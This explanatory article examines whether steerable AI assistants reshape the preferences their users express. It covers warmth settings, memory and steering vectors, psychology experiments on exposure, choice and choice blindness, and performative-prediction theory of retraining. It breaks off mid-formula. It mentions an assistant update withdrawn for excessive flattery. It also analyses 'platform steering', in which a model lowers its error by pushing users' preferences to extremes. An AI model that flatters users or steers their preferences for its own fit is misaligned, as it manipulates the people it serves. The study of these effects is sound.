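# Do steerable AI assistants change the preferences their users later express?

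## What is a steerable assistant, and what would count as changing a preference?

A steerable assistant is an AI assistant that lets the user make lasting changes to how it behaves. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three run on large language models, programs that learn how to write replies from huge amounts of text. A user can ask any of them once for blunter answers, for example, and keep getting them in later conversations. Each feature the user can adjust is a setting, and a set of settings makes up a behaviour profile.

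Companies offer these controls to fit the assistant to the person, but the assistant may also change what the person prefers. Someone who spends a year with a very warm assistant may come to expect warmth, ask for more of it and give a cooler assistant poor ratings. In that case, the settings people pick depend partly on the settings they have already used, and a company that treats those choices as a plain statement of what people want will misread them. An expressed preference is what a user says, rates, picks or sets. Whatever underlies it is harder to measure, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the gap between the two.

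### The controls on offer

ChatGPT has the most fine-grained controls. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji separately to More, Default or Less, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* (2026). Each setting applies to the current chat and new ones. In OpenAI's example of the warmth setting, a user asks for job interview tips. The warmer reply opens with "You've got this", while the cooler one goes straight to researching the company. Turning warmth down should not change the answer's length or completeness. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported that OpenAI announced these controls on 19 December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of its new GPT-5.2 model.

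Alongside the menus, OpenAI offers presets it calls personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical, in addition to the default. A new choice applies to all chats, including old ones. However, a user who has selected Friendly still gets ordinary code when asking for Python, and a saved memory that the user prefers serious replies can override the preset.

Custom instructions are free text in which users describe themselves and the replies they want. In ChatGPT, they apply to new conversations until the user changes, disables or removes them. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* listed instructions for the whole account, instructions for a single project, and "styles" for tone and format. Google added lasting instructions for Gemini to Docs earlier in 2026 and extended them to Drive, Chat, Slides, Sheets and Gmail in September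 (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). The Spanish news site El Plural counted eight assistants that people can adapt in some way, including Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok (*Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA*, 2026).

Memory differs from other controls because it can adjust the assistant without the user choosing anything. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes two kinds of memory in ChatGPT. Saved memories hold details the user has given, while chat history is used to infer things about the user. Google lets paying Gemini users in the United States connect their email, photos and search history. Once they opt in, every new chat starts with this personalisation switched on.

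Few figures exist on how many people use these features. OpenAI's head of applications, Simo, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (November 2025) that many people prefer simple, guided control and that power users want much more granular control, but gave no numbers. The closest figure to a usage rate comes from a screening question in *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026). Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues asked 1,071 people in the US and UK whether they had personalised an AI companion in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions. All were paid survey-takers who had already used chatbots of this kind. About 20 percent (213 people) said yes, but the researchers later dropped 16 of them for misunderstanding what customisation meant, which lowers the share to about 18 percent. The share is probably lower still among the general public.

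Memory reaches more people, mostly without their noticing. In April and May 2025, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 400 ChatGPT users check their saved memories for *Personalization in Practice*, and 238 found some. Yet 68 percent of all participants, and 55 percent of those with saved memories, had not known the feature existed. Having saved memories is therefore poor evidence that a user chose to have them. None of these figures covers the warmth menu.

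### How a setting takes effect

Many settings work by giving the model instructions in the system prompt, a text that the company's software places before the user's message. According to Neumann, Pi and Singh's *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), system prompts define an assistant's "personality" and its limits, and take precedence over what the user types. Anthropic states that the output styles in Claude Code, its programming assistant, modify the system prompt. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT gets tone controls* that ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm menus likely work as an extension of custom instructions. Memory can also work through the system prompt. In the experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), the system prompt contained a summary of the user's past conversations and an instruction to tailor replies to it without mentioning having it.

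A steering vector does without the words. While a language model works on a reply, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, its activations. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, found directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as a taste for luxury. They had one model write replies to please a luxury-minded user and replies to please a frugal one, then trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart from the activations they produced in the model to be steered. The classifier's coefficients give a direction, v. To steer, the software adds that direction to the activations h at selected layers of the model:

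h_steered = h + d · v

The number d is the steering strength. When d is zero, the model behaves as usual. A larger d makes its suggestions more expensive, and a negative d makes them cheaper. In one of the three chatbots that Bo and colleagues tested with 14 people, a slider set d.

### The loop

Take an invented user, Ruth, whose assistant has a warmth slider that runs from 0 to 10. She starts at 4. A year later she sets it to 7. (ChatGPT's real menu has only three positions, so it would record a drift like hers as a single jump or miss it altogether.) In between, Ruth and her assistant have gone round the same circuit many times:

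1. The setting shapes the assistant's behaviour. At 4 it answers a message about a bad week politely and briefly.
2. The behaviour shapes her experience. She may feel helped, or a little brushed off.
3. The experience shapes what she expresses next, whether she moves the slider, rates a reply or words her next message differently.
4. The company keeps records of what Ruth and other users have expressed, and may use them to choose the next default or to train the next model.

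In Ruth's own loop, her setting changes the assistant's behaviour, and her experience of that behaviour affects how she next adjusts the setting. This can all happen within one conversation, without a decision by anyone at the company. The developer's loop goes through the company's records and leads, perhaps months later, to a new model or default, which affects everyone who uses the product, including people who have never opened the settings.

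The user's loop can turn without a hand on the slider. In Gemini, what a user says in one chat can personalise a reply in another. Another of the chatbots in the study by Bo and colleagues adjusted d by itself after every message. The software estimated how dissatisfied the message sounded and in which direction the user wanted to go, and moved the setting accordingly:

d(next) = d(now) + p(dissatisfaction × direction)

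Here p only rescales the result to the range in which steering works. If a user complains that a restaurant is too expensive, d moves towards budget. The rule relies on complaints, which matters if tastes can shift. A user who has grown used to replies she once disliked complains less, so the estimate stays near the point she has grown used to.

It is less clear how far the developer's loop operates in practice. Companies do train models on human feedback, which, as Bo and colleagues point out, fits the models to the average user's preferences. But OpenAI's help page on the warmth menu does not mention training, so menu choices may or may not influence the next model. The two loops would interfere with each other in any case, because "more" warmth means more than the default. If the company changes the default, a user who leaves the setting at "more" is requesting a different level of warmth.

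### Four things that can move

People use the word "preference" for at least four things, and Ruth's year could have changed any of them without the others.

The plainest sense of preference is the setting Ruth picks, which went from 4 to 7. Liking is the pleasure a warm reply gives her while she reads it. Wanting is the drive to open the app and get another such reply. Liking and wanting usually go together, but Ruth might keep returning for warm replies that no longer please her much. The last sense is what she endorses on reflection, the assistant she would choose for herself with a clear head and some knowledge of how the choice affects her.

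Simo gives an everyday example of the last of these. Given the power to edit a husband's traits, Simo might think of making him always agree, but considers it "pretty clear why that wouldn't be a good idea". A user could likewise make an assistant more agreeable, enjoy the result, keep using it, and still wish on reflection that she had left the setting alone. Simo describes OpenAI's problem similarly, as balancing what people say they want in the moment against what they want from AI over time.

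A company can observe some of these four more easily than others. It can automatically record where Ruth sets the slider. A rating she gives straight after a reply is some evidence of liking. Frequent visits may suggest wanting, though her job may require them. To learn what she endorses, someone has to ask her, preferably when she is not in a conversation with the assistant.

### Five ways from 4 to 7

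Suppose the log contains only the two numbers, a year apart. One explanation is that Ruth's taste changed, so warmth she would have found cloying at the start now seems normal to her and she wants more of it.

But she may have learned what she liked all along. At the outset she had never met an assistant at 7 and could only guess. Bo and colleagues remark that people find their own preferences hard to state, because doing so takes some idea of how they compare with everyone else's. Wang and colleagues saw answers swing within a single study. After looking through their saved memories, 91 percent of the ChatGPT users said they would use memory in future. By the end, having put 13 questions to their own chatbots and seen the personalised answers, only 26 percent opted to keep it on. Among Gemini users the figure fell from 92 to 27 percent. Tastes hardly turn over that fast, and it seems likelier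 that people found out what personalisation amounted to. (The researchers had told everyone to switch it on for the study, so some may just have been going back to their old setting.)

Ruth's needs may have changed while her taste stayed the same. The people Skjuve and colleagues questioned had customised their assistants for practical help, emotional support or companionship, and in some cases to get more pushback. If Ruth used hers for spreadsheets in the first month and for company after a bereavement in the eleventh, she could have held the same view all year about how warm an assistant should be in each situation.

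Alternatively, the assistant may have changed. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 over "excessive flattery" and later made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", as ForkLog recounted. In May 2026 a new default model brought more personalisation and fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The following month OpenAI made the same model more conversational, as Gangwar reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (2026). If Ruth's assistant became cooler in one of these updates, she might have moved the slider from 4 to 7 because she still wanted the same warmth as before.

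One possibility is noise. Ruth may have been in a good mood, her thumb may have slipped, or the figures may mean little to her. Bo and colleagues built a version of their chatbot that asks people to compare pairs of replies, partly because users may differ in how they interpret a number for something as subjective as a preference.

Only the first of these explanations is a preference shift, meaning a change over time in the preference itself, and several of them may be true of Ruth at once. A real shift can also have causes other than the assistant, since new friends or a new job can change how much warmth a person likes. The shift is induced only if the system's behaviour caused it, which depends on what Ruth would have wanted after the same year with a different assistant. If she would still have ended up wanting a 7, her assistant did not induce the change. If she would have stayed at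 4, her assistant made a difference, but perhaps only by letting her discover that she liked a kind of reply the other assistant would never have shown her.

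## How could living with a setting change what someone wants next?

Psychologists were studying how experience changes taste long before chatbots existed, mostly with faces, posters, smells and household goods. Their experiments suggest several ways a year with one assistant could affect where Ruth sets her warmth slider. Some would lead her to raise it, some to lower it, and some to leave it where she first put it. None of the experiments involved a warmth slider, so everything said here about Ruth is an inference.

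### Familiarity and fatigue

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some more often than others. People tended to prefer the ones they had seen most. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes this "mere exposure effect" as robust across many domains. But *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* reports no such effect among 24 people who looked at portraits, and in *When twice is better than once*, liking rose only when other items came between the repetitions.

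Ruth talks to her assistant on different days, so her exposure is suitably spaced for familiarity to increase liking. But a year at 4 should make her like 4 more, so she would leave the slider where it is. How much she liked the setting at first also matters. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, while unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. If that carries over, Ruth could grow fond of a manner she finds mildly agreeable, but a year of replies she finds cloying would not make her like them.

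According to *Headlines win elections*, the effect shows up reliably at about ten presentations but can reverse for some materials, especially at 30 or more. A regular user reads 30 replies in a few days. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* summarises one explanation, which is that people first learn from repetition that a thing is harmless, which feels good, and then get bored, sooner if the thing is simple. Users may therefore tire of a stock phrase such as "You've got this" well before they tire of a generally friendly manner.

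Habituation is when a response weakens as its cause is repeated. In an experiment in *Changing the Tune*, listeners heard music expressing one emotion once, twice, four times or eight times, along with music expressing a contrasting emotion. The more often they heard the first emotion, the less they liked it, and after eight hearings they clearly preferred the contrasting one. Their liking for the contrasting emotion had not risen, so they seem to have tired of the first. A similar process would move Ruth away from her current setting, so she might turn the warmth down after months at 7 or up after months at 2.

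Repetition raises liking in some studies and lowers it in others, perhaps because researchers ask for ratings at different times. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* points out that mere exposure studies usually show the items first and collect ratings later, while studies of fatigue have people judge continuously. If timing explains the difference, a company that asks users for a thumbs-up after every reply may detect more weariness than one that asks once a month.

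Ruth's standard of comparison may also shift, so that she judges replies against the ones she is used to. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in cold water, and warmth in a reply may work the same way. Replies that felt friendly in January might feel normal by June, and she would need a 5 to get the impression that a 4 used to give her. She would then move the slider up in small steps, and a return to 2 would feel colder than it did at the start. The amount of warmth she likes to feel might not have changed. It is a guess, though, that people respond to an assistant's manner as they do to water temperature, and the music experiment supports it only weakly, because the contrasting music gained nothing.

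### Wanting, defaults and trying things out

The idea that wanting can outlast liking comes from research on addiction and on rats. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped going after food but still licked their lips at a taste of sugar. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the theory they first published in 1993. The theory holds that certain dopamine systems drive the wanting of drugs and other rewards but not the pleasure of consuming them. It also holds that drugs make these systems more sensitive for a long time in some people, who then want the drug more without liking it more. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* adds that liking may fall. It calls the theory useful but incomplete, because the theory concentrates on motivation and neglects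 what normally restrains it, such as the way people handle frustration.

If warm replies worked like this, Ruth would open the app more often and perhaps turn the warmth up, while her ratings stayed the same. It is very uncertain that they do, since Robinson and Berridge treat behavioural addictions, which involve no drug, as a possible extension of their theory. The best reason to keep considering the mechanism is practical, because a company that counted Ruth's visits as a sign of enjoyment could go badly wrong.

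Inertia is probably a more important explanation for most users. People tend to stay with what they have. For example, more staff save for a pension when their employer enrols them unless they opt out than when they have to sign up. Alós-Ferrer and Granic mention research on a related habit of repeating an earlier choice even when a plainly better option is available, and they suggest that familiarity may explain some of this. Inertia would leave Ruth's slider where it was. If she has left it at 4 for a year, 4 may suit her, or she may have forgotten that the slider exists.

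People may also have to try a thing before they know whether they like it. Some economists hold that people start out ignorant of their own tastes and discover them, incompletely, through experience. Alós-Ferrer and Granic trace this idea to the economist Charles Plott. The ChatGPT users who lost interest in memory once they had seen what it did would fit this account. If Ruth is learning her tastes this way, she could move her slider in either direction, but her biggest changes should come early, when she knows least. A developer would prefer this mechanism to the others discussed so far, because Ruth's later settings would then be better evidence of her taste than her earlier ones.

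### The free-choice experiment

In all of these accounts, Ruth's experience of the replies changes what she wants. But she also chose her setting, and psychologists have argued since the 1950s over whether choosing something makes people like it more.

The argument began with Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Brehm told 225 women students at the University of Minnesota that they were taking part in consumer research. Each rated eight products, among them a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, she could choose one of two products that Brehm offered her. He put it back in its box, tied the box with string and placed it with her belongings. Then she rated all eight again. (Nobody got to keep anything. When Brehm explained this at the end, only two or three of the women showed any resentment.)

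Some women chose between two products they had rated almost equally. Among those who received no further information about the products, the rating of the chosen one rose by 0.26 points on average and the rating of the rejected one fell by 0.66, after a correction for ordinary fluctuation in ratings. The gap between the two therefore widened by 0.92 points, a change psychologists call the spread. Another 30 women received a product as a gift instead of choosing one, and their rating of it did not change after the same correction.

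Brehm's explanation came from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that do not fit together. Turning down a good radio is uncomfortable, and one way to ease the discomfort is to decide that the radio was not so good. By this account, once Ruth had picked 5 over 4, a 5 would look better to her and a 4 worse. If a researcher had put her on 5, she would be like the women who received the gift, and this effect should be missing. An experiment that assigns people an assistant's style therefore cannot measure it.

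### How ratings can spread when no taste has changed

Brehm left 48 women out of the main analysis because they had chosen the product they rated lower. He concluded that leaving them out could not explain the result, since their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose. More than fifty years later, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that an experiment like Brehm's should produce this whole pattern even among people whose preferences never change.

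The argument needs only three assumptions. Ratings reflect people's tastes on average, but with some error. Choices also reflect those tastes, at least in part. The researchers sort the ratings by what each person chose.

For example, suppose 100 people rate a cool assistant and a warm one, and all of them give both a 6 out of 10. These first ratings are too rough to show that people's tastes differ. Fifty of them actually like the warm assistant better by a full point (6.5 against 5.5), and the other fifty like the cool one better by the same amount. All 100 then choose an assistant. People mostly follow their taste but sometimes make mistakes, so 80 pick the one they like better and 20 pick the other.

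Then everyone rates both assistants again. The errors in these new ratings have nothing to do with the old ones, and across the group they average out. The 80 rate the assistant they chose one point above the one they rejected, and the 20 rate it one point below. The average spread is

(80 × 1 + 20 × (−1)) / 100 = 0.6 points.

The chosen assistant started level and is now 0.6 points ahead, although nobody's taste has changed. The choice showed the researcher which way each person had leaned from the beginning, but it did not cause the gap.

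For any such group, if g is the real difference in liking and q is the share of people who pick their real favourite, then

spread = g × (2q − 1).

When people choose by tossing a coin, q is one half and the false spread disappears. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a reply to Chen and Risen based on this fact. The more random the choices are, the less their objection matters. That is a fair point, but in experiments like Brehm's most people choose the item they had rated higher, so their choices are far from random.

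Many of the 48 women may have always preferred the product they chose but rated it too low the first time. Their second ratings would then correct the mistake and move towards their choice, as Brehm saw. Leaving these women out also biased the comparison with the gift group, where the equivalent women remained. A company could misread its own data in a similar way. If users who set warmth to "More" later rate warm replies highly, the setting may have changed what they like, or they may have liked warmth already.

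### What survived the controls

Chen and Risen addressed this problem by moving the choice to the end. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half made the choice after the first ranking and half after the second. The two prints spread apart by 2.20 places in the first group and by 1.75 in the second, even though students in the second group had not yet chosen or known that they would. The difference between the groups could easily have arisen by chance.

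The students in that experiment had only a small chance of receiving any particular print, so Chen and Risen ran another in which 100 students knew they would get the one they chose. This time the spread was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last. The result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), but it suggests that choosing may have a real effect, about half the size the old method would have shown.

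Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the traditional experiment 10,000 times with people whose tastes were fixed. The simulated ratings still spread apart, and more so after hard choices than after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, so noise could have produced decades of results that seemed to confirm the theory in detail. Izuma and Murayama then pooled the four properly controlled studies they could find and got an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of studies that mostly lacked such controls.

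More studies have since raised the estimate again. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that avoid the problem. It found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is usually considered between small and medium, and no sign that unpublished null results had inflated it. Chen and Risen were right about the method, but choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat.

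Another way to answer the objection is to ensure that a choice cannot reflect any taste. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan had people choose between holiday destinations that supposedly appeared on a screen too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense strings for two milliseconds, as Izuma and Murayama explain. People later gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had picked, but their ratings did not change when a computer picked for them. The evidence was not strong, because the effect was significant only under the more lenient version of the statistical test.

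The economists Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested the same idea with real money and found no effect. In each of eight choices, participants picked between two lotteries, one plainly better than the other. The same lottery was the better option for some people and the worse one for others, which let the researchers control who chose it without deception. Participants then chose between that lottery and a new one. Those who had earlier picked it chose it again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had turned it down chose it 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people, far more than most studies in this field.

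These results may be compatible. A lottery ticket comes with stated odds and prizes, so people can work out what it is worth without looking back at an earlier choice. The first choices were also too easy to cause discomfort. The worth of a poster or a holiday is less clear, and in this respect a warmth setting is more like a poster. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, report from the wider literature that choices change preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Ruth's preference between a 4 and a 5 would fit that description.

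How long the effect lasts is less certain. Sharot and other colleagues reported in 2012 that it was still there three years later, but Izuma and Murayama doubt this. The same people made one set of choices on the first day and a comparison set three years later, and they may have chosen more or less carefully the second time. The 2012 paper also reported no significant difference between the two conditions at the later date.

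### Defending a choice one did not make

A group at Lund University in Sweden found a stranger way to separate choices from tastes. An experimenter shows someone photographs of two faces and asks which is more attractive, then uses sleight of hand to give them the one they rejected and asks why they chose it. Most people look at the wrong face and explain why they preferred it, which the group calls choice blindness.

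In Johansson, Hall and colleagues' *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), 40 people each went through three such swaps. They caught about a third of the swaps, even counting the people who only said at the end that something had seemed odd. When they later chose again from the same pairs, they picked the face they had originally chosen 93 percent of the time if there had been no swap, 57 percent after a swap, and 44 percent after a swap they had missed. So after a missed swap, people chose the face they had first turned down more than half the time. Because the experimenters decided which choices to reverse, the tastes people already had cannot explain the difference between 93 and 57 percent.

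The effect on faces may not last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version of the experiment in Singapore. On the day of the choice, people rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations more attractive than the rejected one when they had simply chosen. The gap was 0.91 when they had also explained their choice, and 0.38 when they had explained a swapped one. About two weeks later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58. Only 25 people took part in the follow-up, so the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

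More of the change persisted in political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at a Swedish university how far they agreed with 12 policies. A tablet then showed them some of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. People corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. Minutes later, their views on the altered items had moved about 13 points out of 100 towards the false answer, compared with unaltered items. After a week the shift was a little under 5 points.

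The shift was much larger for the false answers that people accepted, but they had also been less confident in their original opinions on those items, so the comparison across all the altered items is fairer. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who also had to argue for it shifted further than those who only read it out. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

People miss swaps between AI replies too. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of replies, as paid raters do when companies train models, and explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of these swaps. One had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, praised it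 as specific and accurate. Participants could not see the two replies side by side when explaining, which made the swaps easier to miss. Wu did not test whether their later preferences followed the swap.

*The right face at the wrong place* lists several possible reasons why people's preferences shift towards a choice they never made: dissonance, better memory for things they believe they chose, a kind of reward learning, and a wish to be consistent. Any of these could matter for an assistant with a memory. Suppose the assistant wrongly notes that Ruth likes warm replies, and she later reads the note, accepts it and perhaps explains to a friend why it is true. The Swedish results suggest that she could then come to like warm replies somewhat more. This is conjecture, but it could happen without anyone deceiving her, if she mistook a wrong guess for a record of her own wishes.

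### Are preferences found or made?

On one view of preference, Ruth has a taste for a certain amount of warmth, which her settings and ratings measure imperfectly. On the other, she has no exact preference until she has to choose from the menu, and then she puts an answer together from whatever is at hand, including the last setting, the wording of the options and her mood. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein are the best-known proponents of this second view, that people construct preferences as they answer.

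Their classic evidence concerns bets. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the one they turned down. If they had a fixed ranking of the bets, they should put the higher price on the one they chose. Wu recounts a simpler case, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, and none mentioned position as a reason.

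There is also good evidence that tastes are stable. In Chen and Risen's first experiment, some students ranked the prints twice before making the critical choice, and their two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades. Even the altered answers in their own study moved most of the way back within a week, which suggests that participants had an underlying preference to return to.

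The two views imply different outcomes for Ruth. Suppose she had a twin with identical tastes and needs who started at 8, while Ruth started at 4. If people discover their tastes, the two should converge, given enough time and a willingness to experiment. If people construct their tastes, each could settle near where she began and sincerely say that her setting suits her. A company could then wait indefinitely and still not have a measure of either woman's taste unaffected by her history with the product.

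Both are probably true of different preferences in the same person. Ruth may have always hated flattery and may only need to encounter some to find that out. She is less likely to have a settled preference between a setting of 5 and a setting of 6. The evidence on choosing supports this, since weak preferences change most. If so, a strong reaction against a setting deserves more trust than a small adjustment within a range the user finds acceptable.

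The table shows how each mechanism would affect Ruth's slider. The directions are inferences, as are the durations except where the table names an experiment.

| Mechanism | Likely effect on the slider | Expected persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Holds it at the familiar setting, if she finds that neutral or mildly pleasant | Weakens, and may reverse, with heavy repetition |
| Habituation | Moves it away from the current setting | Short, since a break should restore the response |
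| Shifted standard of comparison | Moves it up in small steps, if she wants replies to go on feeling warm | Lasts while she keeps the setting and fades at another one |
| Wanting that outlasts liking | Moves it up, or leaves it alone while she uses the app more | Long if it happens at all, as the evidence comes from drugs |
| Inertia of defaults | Leaves it where it is | Lasts until something makes her look at the menu |
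| Learning by trying | Moves it either way, with large steps first | Long |
| Choosing | Strengthens whatever she picked | Present within the same session; a claim of three years is in doubt |
| A false belief about her own choice | Moves it towards what she thinks she chose | Faces: no trace after two weeks. Political views: about a third of the shift left after one week |
| Constructing an answer on the spot | Depends on how the menu puts the question | Lasts until someone asks in a different way |

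## What happens when a developer retrains on preferences its own assistant has shaped?

A company with many thousands of users like Ruth can use the preferences they express to set the next default or train the next model. Suppose it starts new users at a warmth of 8 out of 10, finds after a few months that they have settled at 6 on average, and makes 6 the new default. If they settled at 6 partly because they started at 8, the next group will start at 6 and settle somewhere else. The company can keep adjusting the default for years and may never reach a stable value. If it does, that value may not be the warmth people would have wanted without the company's influence.

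A default is in effect a prediction of what users want, and in this case the prediction changes what they want. Computer scientists call this performativity. Retraining means that a company fits a model again on data it gathered while the previous version was in use.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true. Their argument, retold in *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), requires only that the outcome vary continuously with the forecast.

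The argument works for the slider too. Let R(x) be the average warmth people settle on when the default is x. With a default of 0 they cannot settle below 0, and with a default of 10 they cannot settle above 10. So R(x) − x is at least zero when x = 0 and at most zero when x = 10, and if R has no jumps, it must equal zero somewhere on the scale. At that point, the average warmth people settle on equals the default. For example, if R(x) = 2 + 0.5x, this happens at x = 4.

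This proves that such a default exists, but there may be several. The proof doesn't provide a way to find them or any reason to think they serve people well.

### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the theory to machine learning. It uses θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. In the slider example, θ is the default and D(θ) is the spread of settings people choose under it. The company usually knows D(θ) only for the defaults it has tried.

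How strongly the data react to the model is its sensitivity, ε. The data are ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if each were a heap of earth. If raising the default by one point moves everyone's chosen setting by half a point, ε is 0.5.

A model's loss measures how badly it fits the data. For a default, the loss could be the squared distance between the default and the setting a user picks. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single point whenever

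ε < γ / L

Here γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and L is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change. The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart:

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce are at most εd apart.
2. The slope of the average loss therefore differs by at most Lεd between the two sets of data.
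3. Because the loss curves by at least γ, this difference can shift its minimum by at most Lεd/γ. After retraining, the two models are no more than (εL/γ) · d apart.

If εL/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so every starting point leads to the same final value. For the squared distance, γ and L are both 2, so the ratio equals ε. If ε is 0.5, each round halves the distance to the final value.

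Retraining can fail to converge if any of these assumptions fails. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example that also applies to the slider. Suppose everyone turns the warmth down to 0 if the default is above 5 and up to 10 if it is 5 or less. The company then switches the default between 0 and 10 forever, and no default matches what people choose. Such jumps occur in practice. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and in Wisconsin the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff.

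Farina and Perdomo propose using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The company would retrain on all the data it has ever collected, then give each user a randomly chosen model from the series. This mixture is close to stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would have fitted the combined data much better. The result is strong because it needs no limit on sensitivity. But the mixture is stable only with respect to data that its own models produced, and it could still be far from people's original tastes.

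### Fitting people or moving them

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit for the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data that model would produce. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and their formulas also apply to an assistant.

Suppose half of a company's users lean towards warm replies and half towards cool ones. Left to themselves, the first group would pick the warmer of two replies 70 percent of the time and the second group 30 percent. The company's model predicts 0.5 + θ for the first group and 0.5 − θ for the second, and people move a little towards what it predicts, by 0.2θ. With μ = 0.2 for their original lean and ε = 0.2 for the influence, the two solutions are

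θ(stable) = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.25

θ(optimal) = μ / (1 − 2ε) = 0.33

The stable model predicts 75 percent for the warm-leaning group, which matches what they then do. The optimal model predicts 83 percent, but the true figure rises only to about 77. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it has made people's preferences more extreme and so easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's loss after deployment into two parts. With φ as the model now in use,

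Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the model's loss on today's data, which a company lowers by learning about people. The second is the change in loss that results from the model's effect on people, and lowering the loss this way is platform steering. If the company now uses the stable model, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.194 on today's data, which is worse than the stable model's. Deploying the optimal model would then lower its loss by 0.011 through its effect on users.

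A company that only retrains would therefore stay with the stable model, because its data contain no evidence of a better one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A company that tests different versions of its assistant on users could find the optimal model, but might not realise that the improvement came from changing those users. "Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest loss, and the users in the example are no better off for having become more predictable.

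How much a company can gain this way depends on its performative power, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define as

P = sup over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of users, z(u) is the current data on user u, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the company took action f. P, the company's performative power, is the largest average change it could cause with any available action. If it could move the default by up to two points, and users' settings moved half as far, its performative power over those settings would be one point. The paper proves that the extra gain from platform steering is at most 4P times a constant for how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the data. A company with little performative power can therefore do only slightly better by steering users than by learning from the data it already has.

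In their market model, power is greatest for a monopoly that can personalise its decisions, and it falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. Steerable assistants are personalised by design, and a user whose assistant has a year of saved memories is unlikely to find another assistant a perfect substitute, so some power seems likely to remain even with competition. An experiment that measures the effect of any one change also gives a lower bound on P, because P is a maximum over all possible actions.

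### What retraining can recover

The convergence theorem covers only weak influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong. He assumes that what people express has two parts:

expressed outcome = αf* + βf

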